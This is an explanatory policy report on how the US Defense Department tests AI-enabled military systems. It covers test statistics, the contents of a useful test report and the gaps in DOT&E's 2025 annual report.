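# Public reporting on the testing of military AI systems: what exists and what it leaves out

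## What is military test and evaluation, and who sees the results?

Military test and evaluation is how armed forces find out whether a weapon, vehicle, sensor or piece of software does what they need before they buy it in quantity and issue it to units. Testing produces measurements, and evaluation is the judgement that testers draw from them. US law specifies who must evaluate a major weapon and who must receive that evaluation before full-rate production begins. The core of that law dates from the 1980s, when legislators had guns, missiles and aircraft in mind. It now also applies to AI-enabled systems, meaning weapons, sensors, decision aids and software tools that use a trained model for part of their function. What an outsider can learn about such a system depends on what the testers measured and who received the results.

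### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing happens during design. The developer or the programme office (the team that manages the purchase of one system) runs it to find faults and check the system against its specification. Operational testing comes later, when typical military users operate the system in realistic conditions so that testers can see whether it succeeds in its mission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, lists live-fire testing as a third type in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). In live-fire testing, government testers check how well a combat-ready system withstands attack and how much damage it does to a target.

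Congress defined operational testing in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code as a field test "under realistic combat conditions", followed by an evaluation of the results. A companion section, which PolicyRisk summarises, bars contractor employees who worked on a system from running its operational tests. Under the same section, a result that comes only from computer models, simulations or documents does not count as operational testing.

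The Javelin anti-tank missile shows why the distinction matters. The Pentagon's test office required soldiers to carry the missile about as far as they would in the field before firing it. Missiles they had carried then failed to leave the launch tube. The Army traced the fault to a badly designed wiring harness on a restraining pin and redesigned the part, according to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997). Firing missiles on a range straight from the crate might never have revealed the problem.

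### The four judgements

An operational test report assesses whether the testing was adequate, then gives up to four judgements defined in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024).

Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, so testers judge the unit and not the machine alone. An aircraft can meet its specification for range and payload and still be unable to deliver a brigade of paratroopers safely. The Air Force saw no need to test a mass parachute drop from its C-17 transport before full-rate production, but the test office insisted. The trials showed that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse.

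Suitability is whether a force can keep the system in use, which depends on its reliability, maintenance, safety, training and ease of operation. The Army judged the Javelin suitable after its first operational test, but the test office disagreed. The Army then modified the launch unit to make it more reliable, and a further test confirmed the improvement.

Survivability is the degree to which a system and its crew can come through an attack and resume the mission. The attack may be electronic, and weaknesses to cyberattack were the main reason systems fell short on survivability in the year covered by DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Lethality is the degree to which a weapon can destroy or disable its target. The test office made the Army include a company of older AH-64A Apache helicopters in trials of the new AH-64D, which provided a baseline for judging the new model's results.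 GAO reported that the new model scored 300 instances of lethality against 75 for the old one and was about eight times more survivable. The new model had no cases of firing on its own side, while the old one had 34.

### Why Congress created an independent test office

Until 1983 the armed services largely judged their own weapons. In June of that year Frank Conahan, a GAO director, told a Senate committee that officials faced enormous pressure to proceed with production whatever the tests showed (Conahan, 1983, *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*). The Navy's own test force had found that the F/A-18's range was too short for the attack role and recommended against approving it for service. In December 1982 the Navy recommended full production anyway, saying it had corrected the problems or would do so.

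Conahan also criticized how test results were reported to Congress, which received them partly through short summaries that the Pentagon called Congressional Data Sheets. The sheet on the F/A-18 left out the range problem. The one on the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun omitted several limitations that the Army's test agency had identified. The Tomahawk cruise missile's sheet didn't give the number of test flights or failures, and it overstated the accuracy of the conventional version. Legislators voted on funding without this information, though the services had it.

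Senator William Roth blamed incentives in his remarks at the same hearing, which are reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019). He said contractors wanted to reach production quickly, as did Pentagon officers and civilians whose reputations were at stake. He saw benefits in that haste, provided someone independent checked the weapon. Later that year, Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, here the test office), over what the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* calls "vehement objections" from Pentagon leaders. When legislators considered abolishing the office twelve years later, one of the law's drafters warned of a return to "students grading their own exams" (Pryor 1995, *Operational Test and Evaluation*).

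The office sits inside the Pentagon but outside the chain of officials who buy weapons. The current law, which PolicyRisk reproduces in *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, protects that separation. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must give both Houses the reasons for any dismissal. The Director may speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's permission, may see any department record the work requires, and may only advise on developmental testing. The Director's annual report goes to the Secretary and to Congress at the same time. An early version of the law went further on individual weapons, requiring that committees receive each report "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the Secretary had. This requirement was a direct response to the Data Sheets, and it meant that the Secretary could add comments but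 nobody could edit the report.

The test office is independent, but it cannot block a programme. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the office has delivered its report, but the report does not have to be favourable. GAO acknowledged in 1997 that the office could not ensure that only proven systems went forward. The office also has to choose which programmes to supervise. Its oversight list had 173 in September 2025, and it has had fewer staff since the Secretary ordered a reorganisation with staff cuts in May of that year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviews that reorganisation.

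### Four kinds of military AI, and why they are harder to test

Military AI falls roughly into four kinds. Target recognition software finds and labels objects in images, radar returns or sound, for instance by marking vehicles in drone video. Decision support software sorts reports, ranks threats or proposes courses of action to staff, who then decide. Autonomous platforms are vehicles, boats and aircraft that steer themselves. These include autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. General-purpose language models, the technology behind commercial chatbots, can draft text, summarise, write code and answer questions on almost any subject. The kinds overlap, since a drone may carry recognition software and a language model may serve as a decision aid.

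Military AI systems differ in how easily a tester can define a correct result. For target recognition, the standard measures are simple. Suppose a test scene holds 100 tanks, and the model labels 90 objects as tanks, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent, and its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Neither number measures effectiveness, which depends on what a unit does with the labels. A language model has no single task to score, and the Pentagon's test procedures for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), exclude generative AI until methods mature.

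Even the simpler kinds are hard to test with the methods that work for a radio or a missile. Engineers who fire a missile at two ranges can usually estimate its behaviour between them, because they understand the physics. A machine-learning model takes its behaviour from patterns in training data, and nobody has a comparable theory of it. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, so good results at two test points guarantee little about the inputs between them. Developers who train twice on identical data may even get two different models. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing (DTE&A) concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing is unrealistic for these systems.

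Conditions also change. A recognition model trained on summer images of one region may do badly in another season or against new camouflage. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, with examples unlike those in training. An enemy can also corrupt the training data or disguise objects to fool the model.

A system that changes after testing may need to be tested again, and frequent updates make this problem worse for AI. After the Javelin's operational test in 1993, the Army made more than 50 design changes, and the test office insisted on a new operational test before the 1997 production decision. Developers may retrain an AI model far more often than engineers redesign a missile, and each new version may behave differently on cases that the old one handled well. DTE&A describes fixed configurations for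 testing as "a thing of the past" and wants assessment to continue after fielding.

Testers also have to establish whether operators can predict what the system will do, notice when it goes wrong and step in soon enough. Mistakes can be hard to notice because a wrong label on a screen looks just like a right one, whereas a radio that fails usually falls silent. A model that is safe when the crew checks its suggestions may be dangerous once they stop checking.

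All of this concerns whether a system does its job. An AI system may also have a dangerous capability, which is an ability that could cause mass harm if someone misused the system or if it escaped control, such as expert help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It can have this ability without anyone having asked for it. A language model bought to summarise logistics reports could be effective, suitable and survivable and still be able to guide a novice through an attack on a power grid. Testers making the four judgements would not discover this unless they looked for it.

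### How far a test finding travels

Consider an invented finding. In an operational test, an Army recognition model that performs well on dry ground misses many vehicles in snow.

The service's operational test agency, which ran the trial, reports first to the programme office. At this stage, company confidentiality is the barrier to information. The testers can count the misses, but the likely explanation, perhaps too few winter images in the training set, is in the developer's files. The Department of Defense manual makes programme managers responsible for getting testers the training data and technical specifications, and has testers help write contract terms on access to the model itself. If the contract doesn't secure enough access, the testers may be able to report that the model fails in snow but not why.

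The test agency also delivers its report to the head of the service. By this point classification applies, so only people with a clearance and a need to know can see information that officials judge would harm national security if released. The snow finding is an obvious candidate for classification, since an enemy who learned of it would know when to move. The law requires each service to give the test office the results of all its operational tests. However, the Department of Defense instruction requires delivery of the full report only for programmes on the oversight list, and the test office has to write its own report only for those programmes.

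If the Army's model is on the list, the test office reanalyses the data and reports to the Secretary and the congressional defence committees, as the U.S. Code requires for major programmes. The report leaves out much of the detail because it summarises the data, which stay in the department. The committees can request more information on operational testing, and the Director must comply. But a classified report remains classified when it reaches Congress, so a senator who reads about the snow problem in one cannot raise it at an open hearing.

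GAO and the department's inspector general, an internal but independent auditor and investigator, learn of the finding by examining records and interviewing officials, possibly years after the test. They publish much of their work, but they too must follow the markings on the records. One marking, controlled unclassified information, covers government information that is not secret but that officials still withhold from general release. It can keep the snow finding out of a published audit even if nobody ever classified the finding.

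The public comes last and faces all three barriers. Its main legal basis for access is a clause on the annual report. If the Director sends Congress that report in classified or controlled form, the Director must also send a version that is neither. Congress extended the clause to controlled information in 2022. The clause covers this yearly summary but not the separate report on the Army's model. A citizen might therefore read that the model was only partly effective, with no error rate or mention of snow, or might find no entry for it.

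## What would a useful test report on a military AI system contain?

If the test office says only that a recognition model is partly effective, a reader can't tell whether the model misses one vehicle in fifty or one in three, or whether the Army has fixed it since. A useful report would also give the version tested, the number of trials, the test conditions, and the error rates by type. It would describe how the model performed with a human operator, how severe its failures were, how it behaved outside its training conditions, and what corrections and retests followed.

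The Pentagon already tells its testers, in public guidance, to collect nearly all of this. The test office's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which the Department of Defense cleared for public release, took effect on 9 December 2024. Its procedures are mandatory for operational testers. Developmental testers have only advice, chiefly the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). On an undated web page, the office responsible for the guidebook says formally approved policy "is not yet available" and sends testers to the guidebook in the meantime. A companion guidebook, dated September 2025, covers autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025).

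The manual gives detailed instructions on what to measure but little guidance on reporting. Its section on reports is a single sentence that refers testers to two general documents, one on operational testing and one on software. The manual has no AI-specific list of what readers should learn from a report, so anyone who wants such a standard has to derive it from the measurement instructions.

### The version and the conditions

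A report needs the model's version number, the date of its training data and the hardware it ran on. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that nobody can generally predict how much retraining will change performance, so the test results apply only to the version tested. Hardware matters because engineers may compress a model to fit the small computer on a drone, and the compressed model may not behave like the one in the laboratory. The manual tells testers to consider this effect.

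A version number doesn't help testers who don't know that a component contains a model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to assure, so that users and testers don't end up with "hidden AI".

Much of this information should be written down before testing starts. The Department of Defense manual requires each test strategy to include a model card and a data card. The model card is a short document that describes what the model is for, how it scored and where it falls short. The data card describes where the data came from and how developers processed them.

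A useful report would describe the terrain, weather, light, jamming and enemy tactics that the system faced, and state whether it faced them in the field or in a simulator. It should list simulated results separately, because a learned model can react to image features that no human would notice. A simulation that looks perfect to an engineer may therefore make the model perform worse or better than it would in the field. Test plans must already separate real from synthetic data. The Department of Defense instruction on operational testing also requires programmes to store, with each data set, the conditions in which testers collected it and any departure from the agreed plan, so a report writer could take this information from existing records.

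### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system comes through 59 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 5 per cent, it would have a 0.95 chance of passing any one trial, and its chance of passing all 59 would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or just under 5 per cent. A worse system would be less likely still to manage it. Testers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. In general, after *n* trials with no failures, the highest failure rate *p* that the result leaves open comes from

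(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The lower the failure rate testers want to demonstrate, the more trials they need. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, they need 299 trials without a failure, and for a rate below 0.1 per cent they need about 3,000. Ten trials without a failure, which may look impressive in a demonstration, are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. If 59 trials produce no failures, the upper limit is 5 per cent. One failure in those 59 raises it to nearly 8 per cent, and the testers would need 93 trials with only that one failure to bring it back under 5.

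"Confidence" here describes the test procedure. A system that fails 5 per cent of the time would pass a 59-trial test less than once in twenty. The chance that this particular system is good also depends on what testers knew about it beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so that once you know the failure rate, the result of one trial doesn't help you predict the next. Fifty-nine frames from one video of one tank are closer to one trial than to 59, because whatever let the model recognise the tank in the first frame is still there in the second. A report that gives the number of images but not the number of separate scenes can overstate its evidence many times over.

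It also assumes that the trials resemble what the system will meet in service. Suppose the invented Army model that misses vehicles in snow had 59 clean trials, only six of them in snow. Those six are consistent with a failure rate in snow of up to 39 per cent. The overall figure of 5 per cent is correct for the mix of conditions on the test range but nearly useless to a unit posted to the Arctic. A report therefore needs the number of trials in each condition as well as the total.

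Machine learning makes this worse. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the errors of many models follow no predictable statistical pattern, and pockets of bad performance can be scattered among good results. The guidebook advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, possibly with different methods. Testers can measure the average with planned trials across a range of conditions. To find the worst case, they search for failures and use each result to choose the next input, a practice known as red-teaming. They should never combine the two sets of results into one total. Because red-teamers choose inputs to break the system, the failures they find can't be used to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. Ordinary trials without a failure also don't prove that no such inputs exist.

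A software update can invalidate all earlier test results. Suppose testers run 30 clean trials, the developer retrains the model, and the testers run 29 more. They now have two small samples, each too small to rule out a failure rate of about 10 per cent, rather than 59 clean trials of one system. With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes argue that a change to the map display can't have affected the fuse. That argument is much weaker for a retrained model, because any part of its behaviour may have changed. In its summary for the 2024 financial year, DOT&E listed software updates among the limitations it had found in testing, and use of the latest version among its common conditions for approving a test plan.

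### Why "90 per cent accurate" is not enough

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. The recognition model detects 90 per cent of real targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of everything else. It therefore flags 9 of the targets and about 50 of the other 990 objects. The operator sees about 59 alerts, and only 9 of them, or 15 per cent, are real.

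A commander could not tell that from the phrase "90 per cent accurate", which might mean that the model detects 90 per cent of targets (its recall), that 90 per cent of its alerts are right (its precision), or that it labels 90 per cent of all objects correctly. By the last measure, which the test office's manual calls accuracy, this model scores 95 per cent, but a model that never raised an alert would score 99. The guidebook gives a similar example of a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and is 99.99999 per cent accurate.

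Precision depends as much on the share of real targets in the test set as on the model. On a range where half of the 1,000 objects are targets, the same model produces 450 true alerts and 25 false ones, so its precision is now 95 per cent. A company could report those results honestly, and the buyer could still find much lower precision in the field, where targets may be rarer.

A report should therefore give four counts: targets detected, targets missed, false alarms, and other objects correctly left alone. A reader can use these to calculate all the common measures and recalculate them for a place where targets are rarer. A combined score is not enough. The popular F1 score, for instance, gives precision and recall equal weight, but the Department of Defense guidebook points out that decision makers weight them differently in most real missions.

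Reporting one error rate without the other can also cause problems during development. The guidebook describes a hypothetical detector of chemical agents whose developer is rewarded for detecting attacks. The developer then penalises missed attacks heavily in training, and false alarms may rise until troops can't use the device. CNAS has a related concern, that technical scores may not track performance in operations, so it wants programme offices to keep revising their measures with testers and operators.

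The four counts are hard to apply to language models, because a summary of an intelligence report can be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth. The manual doesn't cover such models, and the guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as still at an early stage. A report on such a tool would at least have to state what counted as an error, who marked the answers and against what reference.

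### Operators and the cost of an error

The 59 alerts in the example go to a human operator. Suppose an attentive operator rejects 40 of the 50 false alerts and mistakenly rejects one of the 9 real ones. The unit then acts on 18 alerts, 8 of them real. If a tired operator approves everything, the unit acts on all 59. The model and its error rates are the same in both cases, so a report on the model alone would not show that the unit acts on 10 false alerts in the first case and 50 in the second.

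The Department of Defense manual calls for measurements of this kind, including whether users can still predict and interpret the system's actions once it leaves the conditions it can handle. The guidebook adds two known human tendencies, trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little. A useful report would give the share of wrong outputs that operators accepted, the share of right ones they rejected, and the time they took, both at normal workload and under strain.

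A report should also describe the operators. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which oversees the adoption of AI, advises testers to judge operator training using representative troops rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. Measures of how well people and machines work together are less settled than those for the other items. The guidebook describes them as still evolving, and the CDAO has found no ready-made measure for some aspects, such as how well a system explains itself. A report should therefore describe the method along with the score.

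A useful report would describe how severe the failures were as well as how often they happened. Labelling a truck as a tank and labelling an ambulance as a tank each count as one false alarm, though the consequences could differ greatly. Averages can also hide severe failures. If a navigation model is wrong by one metre in 99 trials and by two kilometres in the hundredth, its average error is about 21 metres, although no trial had an error close to that. The manual requires testers to evaluate the consequences of potential errors, and the guidebook refers them to a military safety standard for more detail. For a public reader, it would be enough to sort failures into three or four classes of severity, define each class plainly and give the number of failures in each.

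### Unfamiliar inputs and repairs

The seventh item is performance on inputs unlike the training data, reported separately from performance on familiar ones. Nobody has a theory that predicts where a learned model will fail, so testers have to find out by trying such inputs.

It is hard to decide how unfamiliar the test inputs should be. Testers learn little about how the model will handle new conditions if the inputs are so close to the training data that it passes, or so different that it fails. Researchers are still developing ways to measure this difference, so a report can't yet give one agreed number. It can describe what was new about the inputs (a season, a region, a type of camouflage) and how far performance dropped.

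The report can also describe what the system did with inputs the model couldn't handle. Some designs include a monitor that checks for such inputs and switches to a simpler, more dependable method. The monitor can switch too late or not at all. A report on such a system needs results for the monitor and the fallback method as well as the model.

Finally, a useful report would cover corrections and retests. The Navy's 1982 statement on the F/A-18 didn't separate the problems it had corrected from those it still meant to correct. Under the Department of Defense instruction, programme managers must keep a tracker of deficiencies and review them regularly. They must also set criteria for re-evaluating a system after fielding, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. A report could use the tracker to show whether the programme had accepted each serious fault, corrected it, or corrected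 it and tested again.

The retest has to cover more than the fault. If developers add winter images to fix the snow problem, the retrained model may do worse in the desert, where it used to do well. Testers check for this by rerunning old tests on the new version, which they call regression testing. If they haven't done so, the fault should still count as open.

### What could be published?

All the guidance above concerns what developers, testers and officials should tell each other, and none of the recommendations in the CNAS summary deals with publication either. The Department of Defense guidebook does discuss a similar problem with requests for bids, which can reveal to an adversary what American AI can't yet do. It suggests publishing general requirements, sharing more at closed meetings with industry, and using a classified document where necessary.

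Test reports could have layers too. A workable rule is to publish what shows how good the evidence is and withhold what would tell an enemy which situation to create. An enemy can act on "fails in snow". It can do very little with "the Army ran 59 trials on version 3". Applying that rule to the eight items gives roughly this division, which is a judgement and not Pentagon policy:

| Item | Could be public | Better withheld |
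|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Version number, test dates, which functions use AI | Model design, details of training data |
| Number of trials | Totals, live and simulated | Usually nothing |
| Test conditions | Broad categories, fixed in advance | Simulated enemy equipment and tactics |
| Error rates by type | All four counts for office and logistics tools; for weapons and sensors, whether each rate met its requirement | Exact rates for weapons and sensors, and rates by condition |
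| Performance with an operator | Who the operators were, whether they caught most errors | Reaction times in combat tasks |
| Severity of failures | Number in each class | What triggered them |
| Behaviour outside training conditions | Whether testers tried it, and how widely | The inputs that caused failure |
| Corrections and retests | Number of faults open, corrected and retested | Descriptions of open faults |

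It is hard to decide which error rates to publish. An enemy who knew that an air-defence sensor missed one drone in ten could work out how many to send. The same figure for software that sorts maintenance requests would be useful to taxpayers but not to an enemy. Even reporting only that a sensor failed its requirement reveals a weakness, and the services may reasonably want to delay doing so.

An enemy can also learn from what a report leaves out. If a report lists good results for desert, forest and city but omits snow, the enemy will conclude that the system is weak in snow. Reports therefore have to use the same categories for every system of a given type, and the public version has to treat all the categories alike. For example, it could state that the testers covered five of six planned conditions without naming the missing one.

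Much of the sensitive material also becomes less useful to an enemy over time. Once a programme has corrected a fault, retested the system and replaced the old version everywhere, an enemy gains little from knowing about the fault.

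## What does the Pentagon's test office publish about AI?

The test office's annual report has long been one of the main public sources on how American weapons perform. The latest edition, DOT&E (2026), covers the 2025 financial year (October 2024 to September 2025) and was submitted to Congress on 13 March 2026. Its more than 370 pages contain an introduction, a summary of the year's work, a chapter on test resources and then 87 entries, most of them two to four pages on a single programme. No entry has AI or autonomy in its title.

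### The year's totals

At the end of the year, DOT&E had 173 systems on its oversight list and had published 43 reports. Of the reports, 28 evaluated particular systems, 14 were special reports or reports that Congress required, and one was a classified assessment of missile defence. In 10 of the 28 evaluations, the office had too little data to judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability in full, so it commented on progress instead. Those evaluations drew on early operational tests or on systems that units had received early.

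Where it could reach a judgement, the results were as follows.

| Judgement | 2025 | 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The drop in effectiveness is weaker evidence of a decline than it appears. If each system had a 53 per cent chance of being effective, as the earlier record suggests, four or fewer out of 11 would be effective in about one year in five. The suitability figure is harder to attribute to chance, since the same calculation gives about 6 per cent. But the office evaluates different systems each year, and a year with more immature programmes would produce worse results without any general decline.

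The office also judged whether the testing was good enough. It rated testing as adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, which is close to its record over the previous nine years. The causes it listed included tests on systems that differed from the ones units received, and too little data for rigorous analysis. Some tests left out intended uses of the system. The office often approved test plans with reservations, commonly that the plan didn't cover enough of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical conditions. The invented Army model that misses vehicles in snow could score well under a plan with that gap.

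All of these problems matter for AI, but the totals don't separate AI-enabled systems from other equipment, such as trucks and torpedoes, so readers can't tell whether any of the 28 evaluations concerned a trained model.

### Where AI appears

The introduction, the summary and the chapter on resources mention AI eight times in total, never with a test result. The four mentions in the introduction are general. For example, one list of technologies that testers must keep up with includes AI, as does another of technologies that may improve enemy weapons. The summary mentions AI once, in the title of a finished report to a Senate committee about testing the survivability of AI systems. The three mentions in the resources chapter concern skills that testers need.

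The programme entries most likely to involve AI are those on unmanned aircraft and command software. Three entries are on unmanned aircraft: the MQ-25 tanker, the MQ-4C Triton patrol aircraft and the Army's air-launched effects, which are small drones that a helicopter can release in flight. At least six more cover command-and-control software, the kind most likely to include a decision aid.

Judging by title, none of the 87 entries is about AI. Titles are a crude guide, because an entry on something else can mention a trained component deep in its text. The words "AI" and "autonomy" also don't appear in the full text of seven entries, which cover the MQ-25, a chemical detector, the department's IT modernisation, its health records system, the AIM-9X air-to-air missile, the CH-53K helicopter and the CMV-22B transport aircraft. None of the seven gives a performance figure for an AI component.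 The seven are only a sample, and not a random one, so they can't rule out a mention in other entries.

A system may also use AI even if its entry doesn't mention it. The chemical detector's maker has revised its detection algorithms, but it's unclear from the entry whether they are hand-written rules or a trained model. CNAS raised this "hidden AI" problem about contracts, and the public has less information than testers do to work out whether a system uses AI.

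### Three entries against the standard

The MQ-25 is the closest thing to an AI system among those seven. It is an unmanned aircraft that will fly from carriers to refuel Navy fighters, with pilots at consoles in a ground station. DOT&E's *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* mostly describes a dispute about evidence. The Navy had planned to decide on production in 2023, using an operational assessment that would include the first sea trials. After production delays and quality problems at suppliers, it changed its own criteria in December 2022 to rely instead on flights between June 2019 and December 2021 by a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for.

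The test office judged this inadequate. The prototype differed from the later design in its internal structure, fuel system, communications and network architecture. Boeing had flown the prototype from its own ground station, but the fleet will use one built around Lockheed Martin's control system. Nobody had planned those flights as an operational assessment, and the test office hadn't observed them. The Navy received its first proper test aircraft only in May 2025. The office approved a master plan for testing in November 2025, but when it wrote the entry it had not approved a plan for any operational test. It found that "insufficient data are currently available" to assess effectiveness, suitability or survivability.

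This is useful to publish because legislators can learn from it that the Navy proposed to start production based on evidence from a different aircraft. However, it contains nothing on how well the MQ-25 flies, how much of the flying it does without its pilots, or what has gone wrong.

Two other entries cover software that makes the kinds of error an AI system makes, although the office doesn't present either as AI. One is on the chemical detector, formally the Aerosol Vapor Chemical Agent Detector, a real counterpart to the hypothetical detector in the Pentagon's guidebook, whose developer kept trying to increase detections until false alarms made it useless. According to DOT&E, the programme office and the maker updated the real detector's algorithms "for better detection and fewer false alarms", and added a heat sink and on-screen warnings to deal with overheating. So the detector raised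 more false alarms than the programme wanted. The entry doesn't give the false-alarm rate before or after the update.

The services had run an operational test of the detector in August 2024. The office wrote that retests of the upgraded software and hardware were unfinished, and that it could not yet evaluate the detector accurately. But it had already dropped the programme from its oversight list in July 2025, saying that development had stabilised. The decision on full-rate production was due in March 2026. The office has to write its own report only for programmes on the list, so it may never tell the public whether the new algorithms worked.

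The other entry covers RevX, the billing part of the military's electronic health record system, and gives the most detail of the three on failures. The office found RevX partly effective because staff could register patients, record care and assign medical codes, but not effective for billing from start to finish. Front-desk staff failed to capture some of the personal and insurance details that a bill requires. Other staff then had to repair the claims by hand, and the software gave them too few tools to do it. The office also judged RevX unsuitable because of "poor usability and insufficient user training". It reported that testers couldn't collect data on claims because users were still working through a backlog from the old system.

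Set against the eight items of a useful report, the three entries score like this.

| Item | MQ-25 tanker | Chemical detector | Billing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Partly: how the prototype differed from the later design | No | No |
| Number of trials | No | No | No |
| Test conditions | No | No | Partly: which tasks went untested |
| Error rates by type | No | No | No |
| Performance with an operator | No | No | In words: hard to use, staff poorly trained |
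| Severity of failures | No | No | In words: slow repair of claims by hand |
| Behaviour outside training conditions | No | No | No |
| Corrections and retests | No | In words: fixes listed, retests unfinished | In words: some fixes made, retest planned |

The seventh row applies only to trained models, so it may be unfair to judge the billing software by it. Even without that row, no entry gives a number of trials or an error rate. The entries don't provide enough information to do any of the calculations in the previous section.

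The office's annual report is a summary, and a full evaluation can be much longer than three pages. The billing software had its own report in February 2025, but the testers had done their work in the 2023 financial year. At least 16 months had passed, and the programme had already dealt with several of the findings. That delay is a minor problem for billing software, but a model that its developer retrains every month would have gone through more than a dozen versions in that time.

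The same edition gives more detail about some conventional systems, so secrecy and lack of space cannot fully explain the missing numbers either. The AIM-9X entry identifies each software release under test by number and reports that one of them had so far had one live firing and four flights in which an aircraft carried the missile without releasing it. The F-35 entry names the release meant to be the last for the fighter's older hardware and says it was "predominantly unusable" for further operational test events during most of the year because of unstable software, missing capability and a continuing flow of newly discovered faults. If the Pentagon can publish that about its most expensive fighter, it could also publish the version number and trial count of a recognition model.

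Some of the office's findings are classified. It publicly rated a recent version of the Navy's Aegis combat system as unsuitable because of low reliability, but its verdict on whether Aegis is effective is secret. In its entry on missile defence, DOT&E lists capabilities that the system demonstrated during the year and refers readers to a classified report for the rest. For an AI system that picks targets, the office would probably publish how often it breaks down but not how often it is wrong.

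### What the office lacks

The most informative passages on AI describe what testers can't yet do. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the 2025 edition, DOT&E wrote that testers need more expertise in software integration and data analytics to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". They need it because a recognition model may label thousands of objects in an afternoon, and somebody has to establish what each object really was. A missile shot, by contrast, gives engineers a single event to study for weeks. The office also asked for tools that automatically collect and process test data on any type of system.

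The office had little spare capacity to build these skills. After the Pentagon's recent staff cuts, it planned to study what expertise the test workforce now lacked, including in emerging technology. The cuts had already affected ordinary work. In August 2025, the office could not observe a cyber assessment of the department's cloud-based office software because it was short of staff.

Test ranges are another gap. The office wants ranges where several unmanned systems can operate together safely, with reserved radio frequencies and instruments that record what the systems achieve, so that it can learn how they affect a mission. It also wants live data from autonomous systems fed into the network that links real aircraft on a range with simulated weapons. The Navy has no approved stand-ins for swarms of unmanned aircraft and boats, which it would need to test shipboard lasers against such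 swarms.

Much of the testing of autonomous systems will have to take place in simulation, and the office asked for a "credible synthetic range" for this work. It would support two methods. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the system's actual software on ordinary computers, where it reacts to a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the system's real onboard computer or other parts, which can expose faults that appear only on that equipment. Both let testers run thousands of cases that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage.

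A simulation is credible only to the extent that evidence shows it matches reality, and the office reported that enemies are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build and validate models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two validated threat models available for operational testing. In 2025 the office rejected only one test plan and one master plan, both because the programmes had too few resources to check their simulations.

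In the report's introduction, the office says that measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration is becoming more important as the department uses more AI, and that surveys are often the only way to do it. A well-designed survey can show that a crew found a decision aid tiring. But to learn how many of its wrong suggestions the crew accepted, testers would have to record the suggestions and check them against the truth, which again requires data and people to analyse it.

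The office gave no cost, number of staff or deadline for any of its requests on AI and autonomy. But elsewhere in the same chapter, it reported $530 million for replacing two ships that track missile tests and gave the year each replacement should be fully ready.

### Has AI reporting grown?

The 2024 edition already contained much of this. In it, DOT&E warned that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies such as AI and hypersonic missiles, as Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*. DOT&E also wrote that dedicated operational tests alone can't adequately deal with the complexity of software and AI models. It wanted testers to use data from the whole life of a programme, and had just issued new manuals for this purpose.

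Results were scarcer. DOT&E's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, also part of the 2024 edition, covers an Air Force project to let aircraft, satellites and headquarters share data. The Air Force was releasing new versions of the project's cloud-based command software every quarter. Its test agency had scheduled an operational assessment to go with one release, but postponed it because the software was too immature. No other component of the project had an operational test scheduled yet.

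In September 2024 the vendor led a flight test of the Army's air-launched effects, in which the drone launched from a helicopter, accepted new tasks in flight and landed itself. DOT&E called the demonstration successful but limited, and wrote that the programme was too immature for even a preliminary judgement on effectiveness, suitability, survivability or lethality. The test is also weak evidence because the vendor led it.

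In the 2024 edition, DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* described several technical delays and said the Navy intended to submit two master test plans in the 2025 financial year, an update for the development stage and another for the production decision. The Navy then rejected its own programme office's update for the development stage, so the test office received only the plan for the production decision, shortly after that year had ended. The next year's entry still reported no operational results. Even where testing has gone ahead, it may not show whether an AI tool gives commanders good advice. In the 2025 edition's entry on the software US Cyber Command uses to plan and run its operations, DOT&E noted that most testing had focused on cyber resilience, meaning whether an attacker can break the software.

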